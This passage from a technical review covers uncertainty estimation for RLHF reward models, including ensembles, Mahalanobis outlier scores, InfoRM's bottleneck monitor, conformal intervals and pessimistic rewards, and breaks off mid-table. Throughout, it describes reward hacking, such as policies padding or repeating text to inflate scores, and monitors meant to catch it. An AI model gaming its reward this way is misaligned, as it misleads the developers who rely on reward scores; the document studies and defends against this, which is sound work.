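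An ensemble of ordinary reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues combined the members by assuming that their errors were independent, which understates the variance if they share errors. The combined penalty uses only the variance calculated within each member, so it also leaves out disagreement between members.

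The paper illustrates overoptimisation with a response from a policy that reinforcement learning had pushed into repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored the response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method also achieves the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but their results section covers only best-of-n selection.

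A newer approach recalculates the posterior each time the reward model runs. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples supplied with the input.

### How the methods compare

Most of these papers test one uncertainty method within one training procedure, which makes it hard to tell how good the uncertainty estimates are. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same data:

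- 20 small output networks on frozen features
- 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own output layer
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, applied to the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy
- a Bayesian output layer on frozen features

Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction about which of two responses is better is confident if their intervals don't overlap. A good method should make many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones, and a ranking score combines the two. A reward model that gets 80 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 4 of them confidently, has a score of 40/(80 + 0.2 × 20) − 4/(20 + 0.2 × 80) = 0.37. The factor of 0.2 sets how much accuracy counts relative to well-placed confidence.

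They also measured the calibration of the predicted probabilities and checked whether the true frequencies stayed within the predicted bounds.

The Bayesian layer in this comparison computes Σ from feature differences but, unlike the formula derived above, omits the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) so that Σ takes little compute to update as new labels arrive. In the two-feature example, this changes Σ to diag(401, 5) and the standard deviations to 0.15 and 1.34. The layer also calculates √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) for each response separately, so features that cancel in a comparison still widen both intervals. If every response has a politeness of 10 and the comparisons provide no information about politeness, each response has a standard deviation of at least 10, which would hide the difference between the longer response and the more formal one.

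The researchers trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated every method on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork reward models, which other developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings but ranked below the 20 output networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets.

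Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. The two methods with frozen features did much better when starting from a Skywork model. With a general language model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which can adapt the features during training. Larger models were usually more accurate, but the ranking score improved less and less with size, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, apart from some instabilities. For example, the bounds from the 20 output networks became much less reliable with the 32-billion-parameter general model.

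Starting from a trained reward model complicates what the variance measures. The Bayesian layer computes Σ only from the new comparisons, while the features also reflect the 26 million earlier pairs. A response could resemble many of those earlier examples and still have high variance because the new dataset contains nothing like it.

*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning. It argues that the details of PPO or DPO would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and that testing them in isolation is a more reliable foundation than expensive end-to-end experiments. This is a reasonable way to compare many methods, and it gave clear guidance on starting models. But RewardBench is a fixed set of comparisons, so a method could rank first there and still assign low variance to the errors a policy finds during training.

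## Outlier scores in the reward model's latent space

An outlier score measures how unusual a new response is compared with a reference set of ordinary responses, where each response is represented as a vector. Unlike posterior variance, it can be computed without the preference comparisons. The two methods in this section take their vectors from the reward model's internal representations, known as its latent space.

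### Mahalanobis distance

Let μ be the mean of the reference vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new vector s is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that feature's variance. For example, if two features have means of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25, the point (4, 0) has D² = 16/4 = 4, while (0, 2) has D² = 4/0.25 = 16. The second point has a higher D² even though it is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, because the reference responses vary much less in its direction.

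If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, the probability that an ordinary response lies at least that far out. In two dimensions, the p-value is exp(−D²/2), which is 0.135 for (4, 0) and 0.0003 for (0, 2), so a test at the 1% level flags only (0, 2).

The test becomes less sensitive to a change in any one feature as the number of dimensions grows. In 128 dimensions, ordinary responses have an average D² of 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168. A response that is typical in 127 directions must be about 6.4 standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one before the test flags it, compared with 2.9 in the two-dimensional case.

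AdvPO's uncertainty has almost the same formula as the Mahalanobis distance, but its matrix M is a sum over the preference data, while Σ is an average over the reference set. A thousand times more comparisons of the same kind would cut AdvPO's squared uncertainty about a thousandfold in the directions they cover. That distance would hardly change, because it doesn't depend on how much the reward model has learned about a kind of response.

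### InfoRM's compressed code

A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has 8.4 million distinct entries, and inverting it requires more than 4,096 reference responses. The distance is much easier to estimate with a shorter vector. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a reward model that produces such a vector, although their first aim was to stop reward models from relying on features irrelevant to people's preferences.

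They used the information bottleneck, a method for learning a compressed code S that keeps what is needed to predict a label Y and discards the rest of the input X. Its objective uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of responses and Y is the label recording which one people preferred. The second term penalises information about the responses that goes beyond the label.

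Neither term is practical to calculate for text, so InfoRM maximises a lower bound on the objective:

1. A language model reads the prompt and response, and an extra layer outputs a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the code.
2. Training draws each entry at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. A small network converts the code into a reward.
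4. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence between each entry's distribution and a standard normal distribution.

The KL divergence for one entry is ½(m² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). An entry with m = 0 and σ = 1 for every response has zero divergence but carries no information. An entry with m = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a divergence of 3.8 nats, which becomes a penalty of 0.38 after multiplying by β = 0.1. Training therefore keeps an entry informative only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh its penalty.

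This removes only information that doesn't help predict the labels. If longer answers tend to win in the preference data, information about length can remain in the code even when people don't care about length itself.

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the largest ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even with 25% of the labels flipped.

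They also found that when overoptimisation occurred, many of the policy's responses had outlying latent codes. They proposed the cluster separation index to measure how far the policy's codes have deviated as a group, and suggested using it to decide when to stop training.

### Penalising and counting outliers

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extend InfoRM with Mahalanobis distance. They encode a set of SFT responses as latent vectors with 128 or 256 entries, compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors once, and then measure each new response's distance from the SFT distribution.

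Their penalty, called IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), changes the reward to

r(x, y) − γ · D(x, y)

where D is the distance itself, not its square. The best value of γ in their tests was 0.1. With 128 dimensions, an ordinary response has a distance of about 11.3 and loses 1.13 points, while one at a distance of 20 loses 2 points. The unfamiliar response must therefore score 0.87 points higher to be worth writing.

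The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), used to monitor training, is the share of the policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. If the SFT codes were exactly normal, a policy that had not drifted would have a MOP of about 1%.

The codes are only roughly normal, so Miao and colleagues discard SFT codes outside a high-probability ellipsoid before applying the test. They also apply a mapping that preserves local structure and makes the hacked responses stand out more. After these steps, the p-value is no longer an exact false-alarm rate. In the two-dimensional example, removing the outermost 10% of the reference points would shrink the estimated variances by about a quarter, and the 1% test would then flag 3.2% of ordinary responses. A rise in MOP during a run is therefore more informative than its absolute level.

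### What the InfoRM experiments found

The 2025 experiments used four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then ran PPO on prompts from both sets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it repeated itself heavily, refused an innocent request out of excessive caution or strayed far from the question.

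On prompts from fifteen datasets, the hacked responses were clear outliers for all four models, while the policy's other responses stayed close to the SFT cloud. On one model and dataset, the researchers also tried Euclidean distance, under which the groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distance, which was close to zero for nearly every response.

These labels cover faults that make a response look obviously unlike an ordinary answer. They don't cover a fluent answer that makes a false claim, which a reward model might also overrate. The experiments also had no gold score, so they show only that distance picks out three kinds of bad response, not that it tracks reward error.

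GPT-4 also judged the trained policies against each other, which separates the effect of the new reward model from that of the distance penalty. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Language model | InfoRM over standard, helpful | InfoRM over standard, harmless | Adding IBL to InfoRM, helpful | Adding IBL to InfoRM, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.6 | 56.0 | 4.0 | 22.9 |
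| Llama3-8B | 20.4 | 62.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9 | 59.1 | 12.1 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 | 63.8 | 3.4 | 15.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the standard reward model with InfoRM, a change that involves no distance measure. InfoRM was somewhat more accurate than a standard reward model on unfamiliar comparisons (68.7% against 64.9% on RewardBench with Llama2-7B) and about equally accurate on familiar ones. With Llama2-7B, policies trained against InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers, so the bottleneck seems to have reduced the reward model's reliance on length despite the theoretical concern.

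IBL adds less, mostly on the harmless prompts, where some hacking remained with InfoRM alone. When the researchers used twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, which made hacking rarer, IBL's lead over InfoRM alone fell to 2.3 points on helpful prompts and 8.7 on harmless ones.

They also compared IBL with a KL penalty, using InfoRM as the reward model for both. IBL led by 34 to 46 points on helpful prompts but only 4 to 6 points on harmless ones. This suggests that the KL penalty controlled hacking nearly as well as IBL on harmless prompts, where hacking was common, but held back useful changes on helpful prompts, where hacking was rare.

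In runs against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. Win rates also fell late in these runs. The codes come from InfoRM even when another model provides the reward, so developers can use InfoRM purely as a monitor. With Llama2-7B, stopping a standard run when MOP rose gave better results than a KL penalty on two sets of prompts. MOP stayed low in runs with IBL, but this is weak evidence of less hacking because IBL penalises the same distance that MOP uses.

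### The SFT reference set

Distance from the SFT responses, like the KL penalty, can grow even as the policy moves towards the preference data. In the two-dimensional example, if the compared responses cluster around (0, 2), the test still flags a policy's responses there, with p = 0.0003.

Miao and colleagues justify IBL by deriving it from pessimism. They assume that the reward is a linear function of the code, that codes have mean zero, and that the compared responses are independent draws from the SFT model. The difference between two compared codes then has twice the SFT covariance. A worst-case calculation like AdvPO's gives a penalty proportional to the code's Mahalanobis length. They then measure this length from the SFT mean instead of from zero.

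The assumption about the compared responses doesn't fit their main experiments. They fine-tuned the SFT models on ShareGPT conversations but trained the reward models on Anthropic's existing comparisons, whose responses those SFT models had not written. In a separate summarisation test, they used the Reddit data for both stages, and IBL gave a further gain there too.

The derivation also treats the worst case for the policy's average reward as equal to the average of each response's worst case. The two differ when responses move in opposite directions, as in the earlier example where answers become more formal on one prompt and less formal on another. IBL penalises both changes, so it is more pessimistic than AdvPO.

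### Outliers in a standard reward model

Miao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the latent space of a standard reward model and did not find it. The responses were more scattered, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that IBL and MOP apply only to InfoRM's latent space. A developer with a standard reward model would therefore need to train an InfoRM before using either.

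This doesn't necessarily contradict the AdvPO experiments, in which uncertainty from an ordinary reward model's features tracked reward error. Those experiments followed whole training runs and measured distance from the preference data, while Miao's team examined individual responses and measured distance from the SFT model.

The evidence from the standard reward model is also limited, because it consists of two-dimensional plots of a much higher-dimensional space. Such plots can distort distances, so they don't rule out that a Mahalanobis score computed in the full space would be useful.

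### Prediction error as an outlier score

Yu, Wu and Block use a score that doesn't require a special reward model. They adapt random network distillation, a reinforcement learning method that encourages agents to explore. A small predictor network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network on situations the agent has met. The predictor's error tends to be larger in unfamiliar situations, so the agent receives a bonus for high error. Yu and colleagues penalise high error instead, and call this penalty "caution".

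They also replace the random network with the reward model itself. The target T(x, y) is the hidden state after the reward model's first ten layers, and the predictor P(x, y) learns to match it on ordinary responses. The score for a new response is

α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

A linear example shows why the error rises on unfamiliar responses. Suppose the target is 2 × length + 3 × formality, and the predictor starts at 0.5 × length − 1 × formality. The training responses vary in length but all have a formality of zero, so the weight on formality doesn't affect the training error. Training therefore corrects the weight on length to 2 but leaves the weight on formality at −1. A response with length 0 and formality 3 then has a squared error of (9 − (−3))² = 144. A response with length 20 and formality 0 has an error of zero, even if its length is far outside the training range. Random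 priors make ensemble members disagree for the same reason, and they also fail to flag responses that are unusual only in length. A real predictor is nonlinear, so its error may also rise at extreme lengths, but this isn't guaranteed.

The reference set consists of responses that the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote to training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The researchers used up to 5,000 unlabeled examples and treated them as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. The main reward model was an existing one from the OpenAssistant project, so the score measures how much a response differs from the policy's usual answers, and only indirectly how far it is from the preference comparisons used to train the reward model.

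### Results with best-of-n selection

Yu and colleagues tested caution on new GSM8K questions, harder mathematics problems from MATH-500 and varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They used the predictor trained on GSM8K for all three. They judged answers only by whether they were correct, so they needed no gold model. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

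| Questions | Reward only | Prediction error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points and the best accuracy by 3.3 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is the relative improvement of the best penalized result over the reward model's result at n = 512.

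The middle column gives results for choosing the response with the lowest prediction error, ignoring the reward. This method beat the reward model on all three sets and beat the combination on the two harder ones. So on these tasks, choosing the most typical-looking response works better than choosing the one with the highest reward. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the score identifies where the reward model is wrong.

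Part of the benefit probably comes from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a particular marker, and the policy's answers usually included the marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that most responses contain the right answer on easier problems, and that using prediction error alone at least filters out badly formatted ones. Open-ended answers have no comparable marker.

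The choice of prediction target strongly affects accuracy. On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 71.2% at n = 512. Across the settings tested, adding the prediction error raised this to at most 74.9% with a random target and 81.0% with the reward model's hidden state as the target. Both peaks came at a weight of 0.8 on the prediction error, where 0 means using only the reward and 1 means using only the error. With the hidden-state target, accuracy was still above 80% at a weight of 0.6, so the method doesn't seem to need very precise tuning.

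Predictors that fitted the hidden state better gave lower accuracy. Simplified predictors had training errors of 0.24 to 0.28 and accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2% at n = 512. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had an error of 0.127 and accuracies of 78.4% to 80.2%. This is probably because a better predictor is also accurate on unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. Developers can't choose a predictor by how well it fits and need an independent measure of answer quality.

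The paper also proves that caution beats ordinary best-of-n selection by a margin that grows with √log n. The proof assumes that responses are normally distributed, that true reward is linear, and that the reward model is exactly right in the familiar directions and errs only in unfamiliar ones, which have no effect on true reward. It therefore assumes the link between distance and error that a practical test would need to establish. It also uses a random target, which worked much less well in the experiments.

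### Choosing between the two scores

Mahalanobis distance takes very little computation once a suitable code exists. With 128 entries, each score needs about 16,000 multiplications, and the reward model has already produced the code. The main burden is training the reward model with a bottleneck, which requires the preference data. Caution works with any reward model whose hidden states are accessible, and needs only prompts and the policy's responses to them. But it adds a second network that takes about as much compute to run as the reward model.

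Mahalanobis distance also assumes that ordinary responses form one roughly elliptical cloud. With the two clusters from the earlier example, at −10 and +10, it gives the empty midpoint a distance of zero and points in the clusters a distance of 1. InfoRM makes this less likely by pulling all the codes towards one normal distribution. A predictor assumes no shape, but its error has no natural scale or p-value. The error can also be high for a familiar response if its hidden state is hard to predict.

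InfoRM's compression can hide the change a monitor is meant to detect. If the preference data contain no tables, training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and a response full of tables may get a latent code close to those of the training data. Caution uses a hidden state that has not passed through a bottleneck, so it may retain more of this information. It can still miss the tables if its predictor generalises to them.

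The two methods were also tested under different amounts of optimisation pressure. Miao and colleagues trained policies against IBL, so the policies could have learned to write bad responses with ordinary codes. Yu and colleagues used best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged, so their tests don't show whether a policy trained against caution would learn to write bad responses on which the predictor has low error.

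## Prediction intervals corrected for distribution shift

An outlier score shows that a response is unusual, but not how wrong its predicted reward might be. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses a model's errors on cases held out of training to put an interval around each new prediction. The interval contains the true value with a chosen probability.

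### From held-out errors to an interval

Suppose people have rated 999 held-out responses. The error on each is the absolute difference between its rating and the reward model's score. If q is the 900th smallest error, every new response with score r gets the interval from r − q to r + q.

This interval contains the new response's rating at least 90% of the time if the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new response's unknown error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. With n held-out cases and an allowed miss rate of α, q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the reward model or the shape of its error distribution, but a poor reward model produces wide intervals.

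Policy drift breaks exchangeability, because the new response no longer comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. If the policy now favours responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, the new error will tend to be larger than most of the held-out errors. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test cases drawn from the same distribution, but only 82.2% after they resampled the test cases to shift two of the five inputs. Real shifts can reduce coverage further. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023), the coverage of 90% intervals fell to 66% on one dataset and 60% on another.

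### Weighting the held-out cases

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by counting each held-out case in proportion to how much likelier it is under the new distribution:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here x is a prompt with its response. If the prompt distribution stays the same and the reference policy wrote the held-out responses, w is the ratio π/π_ref. Each held-out error gets weight w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)). The new response's weight, w(x) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to an infinite error that stands in for its unknown error. The new q is the smallest value for which errors no larger than q have at least 90% of the total weight.

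Each case's share is the probability that it is the new one, for someone who sees all 1,000 cases but doesn't know which is new. This probability is proportional to the case's w. When every w is 1, each share is 1/1,000 and the method reduces to the ordinary one.

Suppose 800 of the 999 held-out responses are short, with errors below 1, and 199 are long, with errors spread evenly between 1 and 3. The ordinary q is 2.0. The policy then drifts from 20% long responses to 80%, so long responses have a weight of 4 and short ones 0.25. The ordinary interval now covers the short responses and half of the long ones, or 60% of the policy's responses. The weighted q for a long response is 2.75, which restores coverage to 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that a correction can also narrow the interval if the shift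 makes easy cases more common.

The weight of the new response also affects q. The table shows which held-out error sets q when all 999 held-out cases have a weight of 1 and the target is 90%.

| Weight of the new response | Held-out error that sets q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900th smallest |
| 10 | 909th |
| 50 | 945th |
| 100 | 990th |
| 111 | 999th (the largest) |
| above 111 | none: the interval is infinite |

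When w exceeds 111, w/(999 + w) is greater than 0.1, so the infinite error has more than a tenth of the weight and no finite interval can reach 90%.

This method is distance-aware and has a coverage guarantee. The interval widens as w rises, regardless of the score or how closely several reward models agree on it. If w is correct and people's judgement of a given response doesn't change, at least 90% of intervals contain the rating, averaged over draws of held-out cases and of responses from the new policy. Because q comes from measured errors, the interval widens more when the reward model does worse on the responses that have become common.

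The weights measure distance by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write a response, regardless of how much its content resembles the data. A response unlike anything in the data therefore has a weight of 1 if both policies are equally unlikely to write it, and its interval is no wider than an ordinary one. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes a variant, localised conformal prediction, that instead weights each held-out case by its distance from the new input. This variant is closer to the feature-space measures, but it targets coverage near a particular input and does not correct for a known shift.

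### What the correction costs

Unequal weights reduce the amount of useful data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is roughly n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new and old distributions. For best-of-64 selection, 999 held-out cases are worth only about 31. On the wing data, weighting with the true ratios brought average coverage back to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from trial to trial, by about as much as the smaller effective sample would predict.

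Best-of-n selection is still a fairly favourable case. Its ratio is n·u^(n−1), where u is a response's position in the reward ranking, and it never exceeds n. With 999 held-out responses from the reference policy, the intervals for best-of-64 would therefore usually be finite. Developers can also estimate u by sampling and scoring more responses, without computing the probability of any text.

Reinforcement learning puts no such limit on the ratio. In the earlier example of a policy that makes every token 5% more probable, the ratio passes 111 after 97 tokens. At 200 tokens it is about 17,000, and a finite 90% interval would require roughly 156,000 held-out ratings of weight 1. The interval may therefore be infinite for almost every response of ordinary length, including harmless rewordings.

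When other models or people wrote the held-out responses, the ratio is also unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and using its odds that an input is new, p/(1 − p), as the weight. Two kinds of classifier gave 91.0% coverage on the wing data, which have only five inputs. One of them sometimes assigned a probability of 1, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. With text, a classifier might distinguish a heavily optimised policy's responses from the old ones almost perfectly. Held-out cases would then have weights near 1/99 and new responses weights near 99, and every interval would be infinite even with these limits.

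The correction is easier if the shift acts only through one simple variable, because the ratio for that variable is then enough. Suppose a policy raises the share of responses that are lists from 8% to 50% and otherwise writes as before. Lists then have a weight of 6.25 and other responses 0.54, and 999 calibration cases are easily enough for weights of this size. The intervals would reflect the reward model's measured errors on lists, even though no single list looks unusual. But optimisation usually changes many things at once, and the weights don't correct for any variable left out of the ratio.

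Robust conformal prediction, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes it, widens the threshold enough to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. It does not require estimating ratios, but someone must choose the distance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the policy drifts further.

### Ratings, comparisons and judge models

Calculating an error requires the true value for each held-out case, but preference data contain only choices, not rewards. One could instead predict the choice, using a set that contains the first response, the second or both, but such sets mostly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, a perfect model is right 75% of the time when it names one response, and it must name both in at least 60% of cases to reach 90% coverage.

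Numerical ratings avoid this problem, and most of the recent work uses them. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built intervals for language models prompted to rate text from 1 to 5. They compared nine conformal methods, using half of each dataset's human ratings for calibration and half for testing. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one standard method, conformalised quantile regression, covered 91% to 94% of ratings of summaries and 95% to 97% of ratings of reasoning. Its intervals were 1.15 to 2.87 points wide on summaries and 3.04 to 3.82 on reasoning. The whole scale spans only 4 points, so the reasoning intervals are valid but give almost no information about quality. For comparisons, Sheng and colleagues point to work by Jung and co-authors (2024), whose method controls how often a judge's choices agree with people's.

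*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) averages the endpoints of several judges' intervals, giving more weight to judges that tend to agree with the rest. On its own, this weighting would favor errors that the judges share, as ensembles do. A calibration step on separate human ratings then widens the combined interval until it reaches the target coverage. This also allows for errors that all the judges make, but only at the rate they occur in the calibration data, because the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution. Neither paper corrects for policy drift.

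### Coverage for the responses that optimisation selects

A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over responses, so it need not hold for the ones that optimisation selects. In the earlier example, summaries A, B and C had errors of −0.8, −0.6 and +1.4. An interval of ±1 around each score contains the true quality of A and B but not of C, the one that best-of-3 selects. Coverage is therefore two-thirds overall but zero for the selected summary.

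Guaranteeing 90% coverage separately for every input would solve this, but Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can do so for all distributions and keep the average interval length finite, unless individual inputs recur with positive probability. Treating the selected responses as the new distribution when computing the weights helps, because the guarantee then averages over what the policy writes. Even so, the 10% of responses that the intervals may miss could all be of one kind that the reward model badly overrates.

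The intervals can also lose their coverage guarantee if developers use them in training. The standard weighted method requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. But a policy trained on interval-adjusted rewards depends on the held-out errors, because those errors determined the intervals. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that earlier methods can provide valid sets for a given policy, but that using the sets to choose a policy removes the guarantee.

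Their alternative is to calibrate the policy itself. They start with a safe policy π₀, an optimised policy π and labels showing which of the safe policy's past actions broke some constraint. They then cap the optimised policy at β times the safe one:

π_β(y|x) ∝ min(π(y|x), β · π₀(y|x))

With β = 100, a response whose ratio was 17,000 has its probability capped at 100 times its probability under the safe policy, before rescaling. This cap keeps the weights from growing too large. The algorithm raises β from a small value and stops before the weighted estimate of the violation rate, including a worst-case allowance for the next action, exceeds the user's limit. The guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm selects, up to a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced.

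Prinster and colleagues tested this on an artificial sequence-design task with a 14-million-parameter language model. Without the cap, over 80% of the policy's sequences soon broke the constraint, whereas the capped policies kept the violation rate under control and could still improve. The sequences were only 32 tokens long, and the method used approximate weights because exact ones take too much computation. The method controls the average violation rate and doesn't give an interval for an individual reward.

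### Quantile regression in UARM

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply conformal prediction directly to a reward model. Their method, UARM, trains on numerical ratings and predicts several quantiles of the rating a response might receive. The loss for the quantile at level τ is

τ · max(0, r − q̂) + (1 − τ) · max(0, q̂ − r)

where r is the rating and q̂ the estimate. For τ = 0.9, each point of underestimation costs 0.9 and each point of overestimation costs 0.1, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the estimate. The median serves as the reward.

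The quantiles divide the scale into bins that should be equally probable. For each held-out response, UARM finds the smallest k for which the narrowest block of k adjacent bins contains the actual rating. Conformal calibration turns these values of k into a single number, m. The interval for a new response is its narrowest block of m adjacent bins, so its width can vary between responses even though m is fixed.

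UARM uses the width in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and replaces each reward rᵢ with an advantage, (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a response more probable. UARM treats the width as noise, with variance nᵢ = (width/1.645)² for 90% intervals, and subtracts the average noise from the group's variance to get a signal variance s². The new advantage is

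s² / (s² + nᵢ) · (rᵢ − μ)/s

The conversion to variance looks too large, because a 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, not 1.645.

In the paper's illustration, the mean reward of four responses is 9. A padded response scores 20 and has an advantage of 1.66, while a good one scores 8 and has an advantage of −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 4 for the others, UARM cuts the padded response's advantage to 0.38. The good response's advantage is still negative, at −0.20, because the inflated score still counts fully in the mean. Unlike pessimism, UARM shrinks an uncertain response's advantage towards zero without changing its sign, so the policy still moves towards the padded response, but more slowly.

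Pan and colleagues tested UARM on three datasets, holding out 20% of the training data for calibration. They ranked test responses by uncertainty, took the more certain half, and measured how much of the variation in ratings each method explained (R²).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
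| Weighted conformal prediction | 0.438 | 0.646 | 0.883 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on all three, though R² depends on the accuracy of the rewards as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates. These tests involved no policy drift, so the weighted method had little to correct.

UARM's coverage theorem assumes there is no distribution shift, because it requires the calibration data and the policy's responses to be exchangeable. UARM uses no density ratio to correct for shift. Its quantiles describe the spread of ratings, which is largely aleatoric, and nothing makes the interval between them widen on unfamiliar responses. If highly rated lists all received similar ratings, the model could give a much longer list a high reward and a narrow interval. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift during optimisation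 may make the intervals unreliable. They claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for reward prediction on fixed test sets.

They propose recalibrating during training as future work. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi et al., 2026) already does this for mathematics, science and coding tasks, periodically recomputing conformal thresholds on fresh samples from the current policy. It uses the thresholds to decide how many responses to generate per prompt, and it gets its labels from automatic checks against known answers or unit tests. A reward model for open-ended writing would need new human ratings at every recalibration.

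## Using the measure in training, and refitting as the policy moves

Developers can use an uncertainty estimate to lower a response's reward, exclude the response from training or decide when to stop training. All three uses keep the policy close to responses that the reward model can already score accurately. Developers can also refit the reward model as the policy moves, so that its scores stay accurate over a wider range of responses.

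### A pessimistic reward from one formula

Most of the penalties described so far subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance, and developers choose the multiple by trial and error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several of these penalties from a single formula.

They treat a response's reward r as random, with a distribution p such as the posterior of a Bayesian reward model. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but must pay β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

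min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z. Q* moves probability from high rewards to low ones. Substituting it gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log Z + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the pessimistic reward is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The pessimistic reward is then μ − σ²/(2β), which is the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

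When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing p much, and the reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, and the reward approaches the lowest value with nonzero probability under p, which for an ensemble is the lowest of the members' scores. The table applies both formulas to response B from the earlier ensemble example, where four members gave it scores of 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 5.0.

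| β | Exact formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
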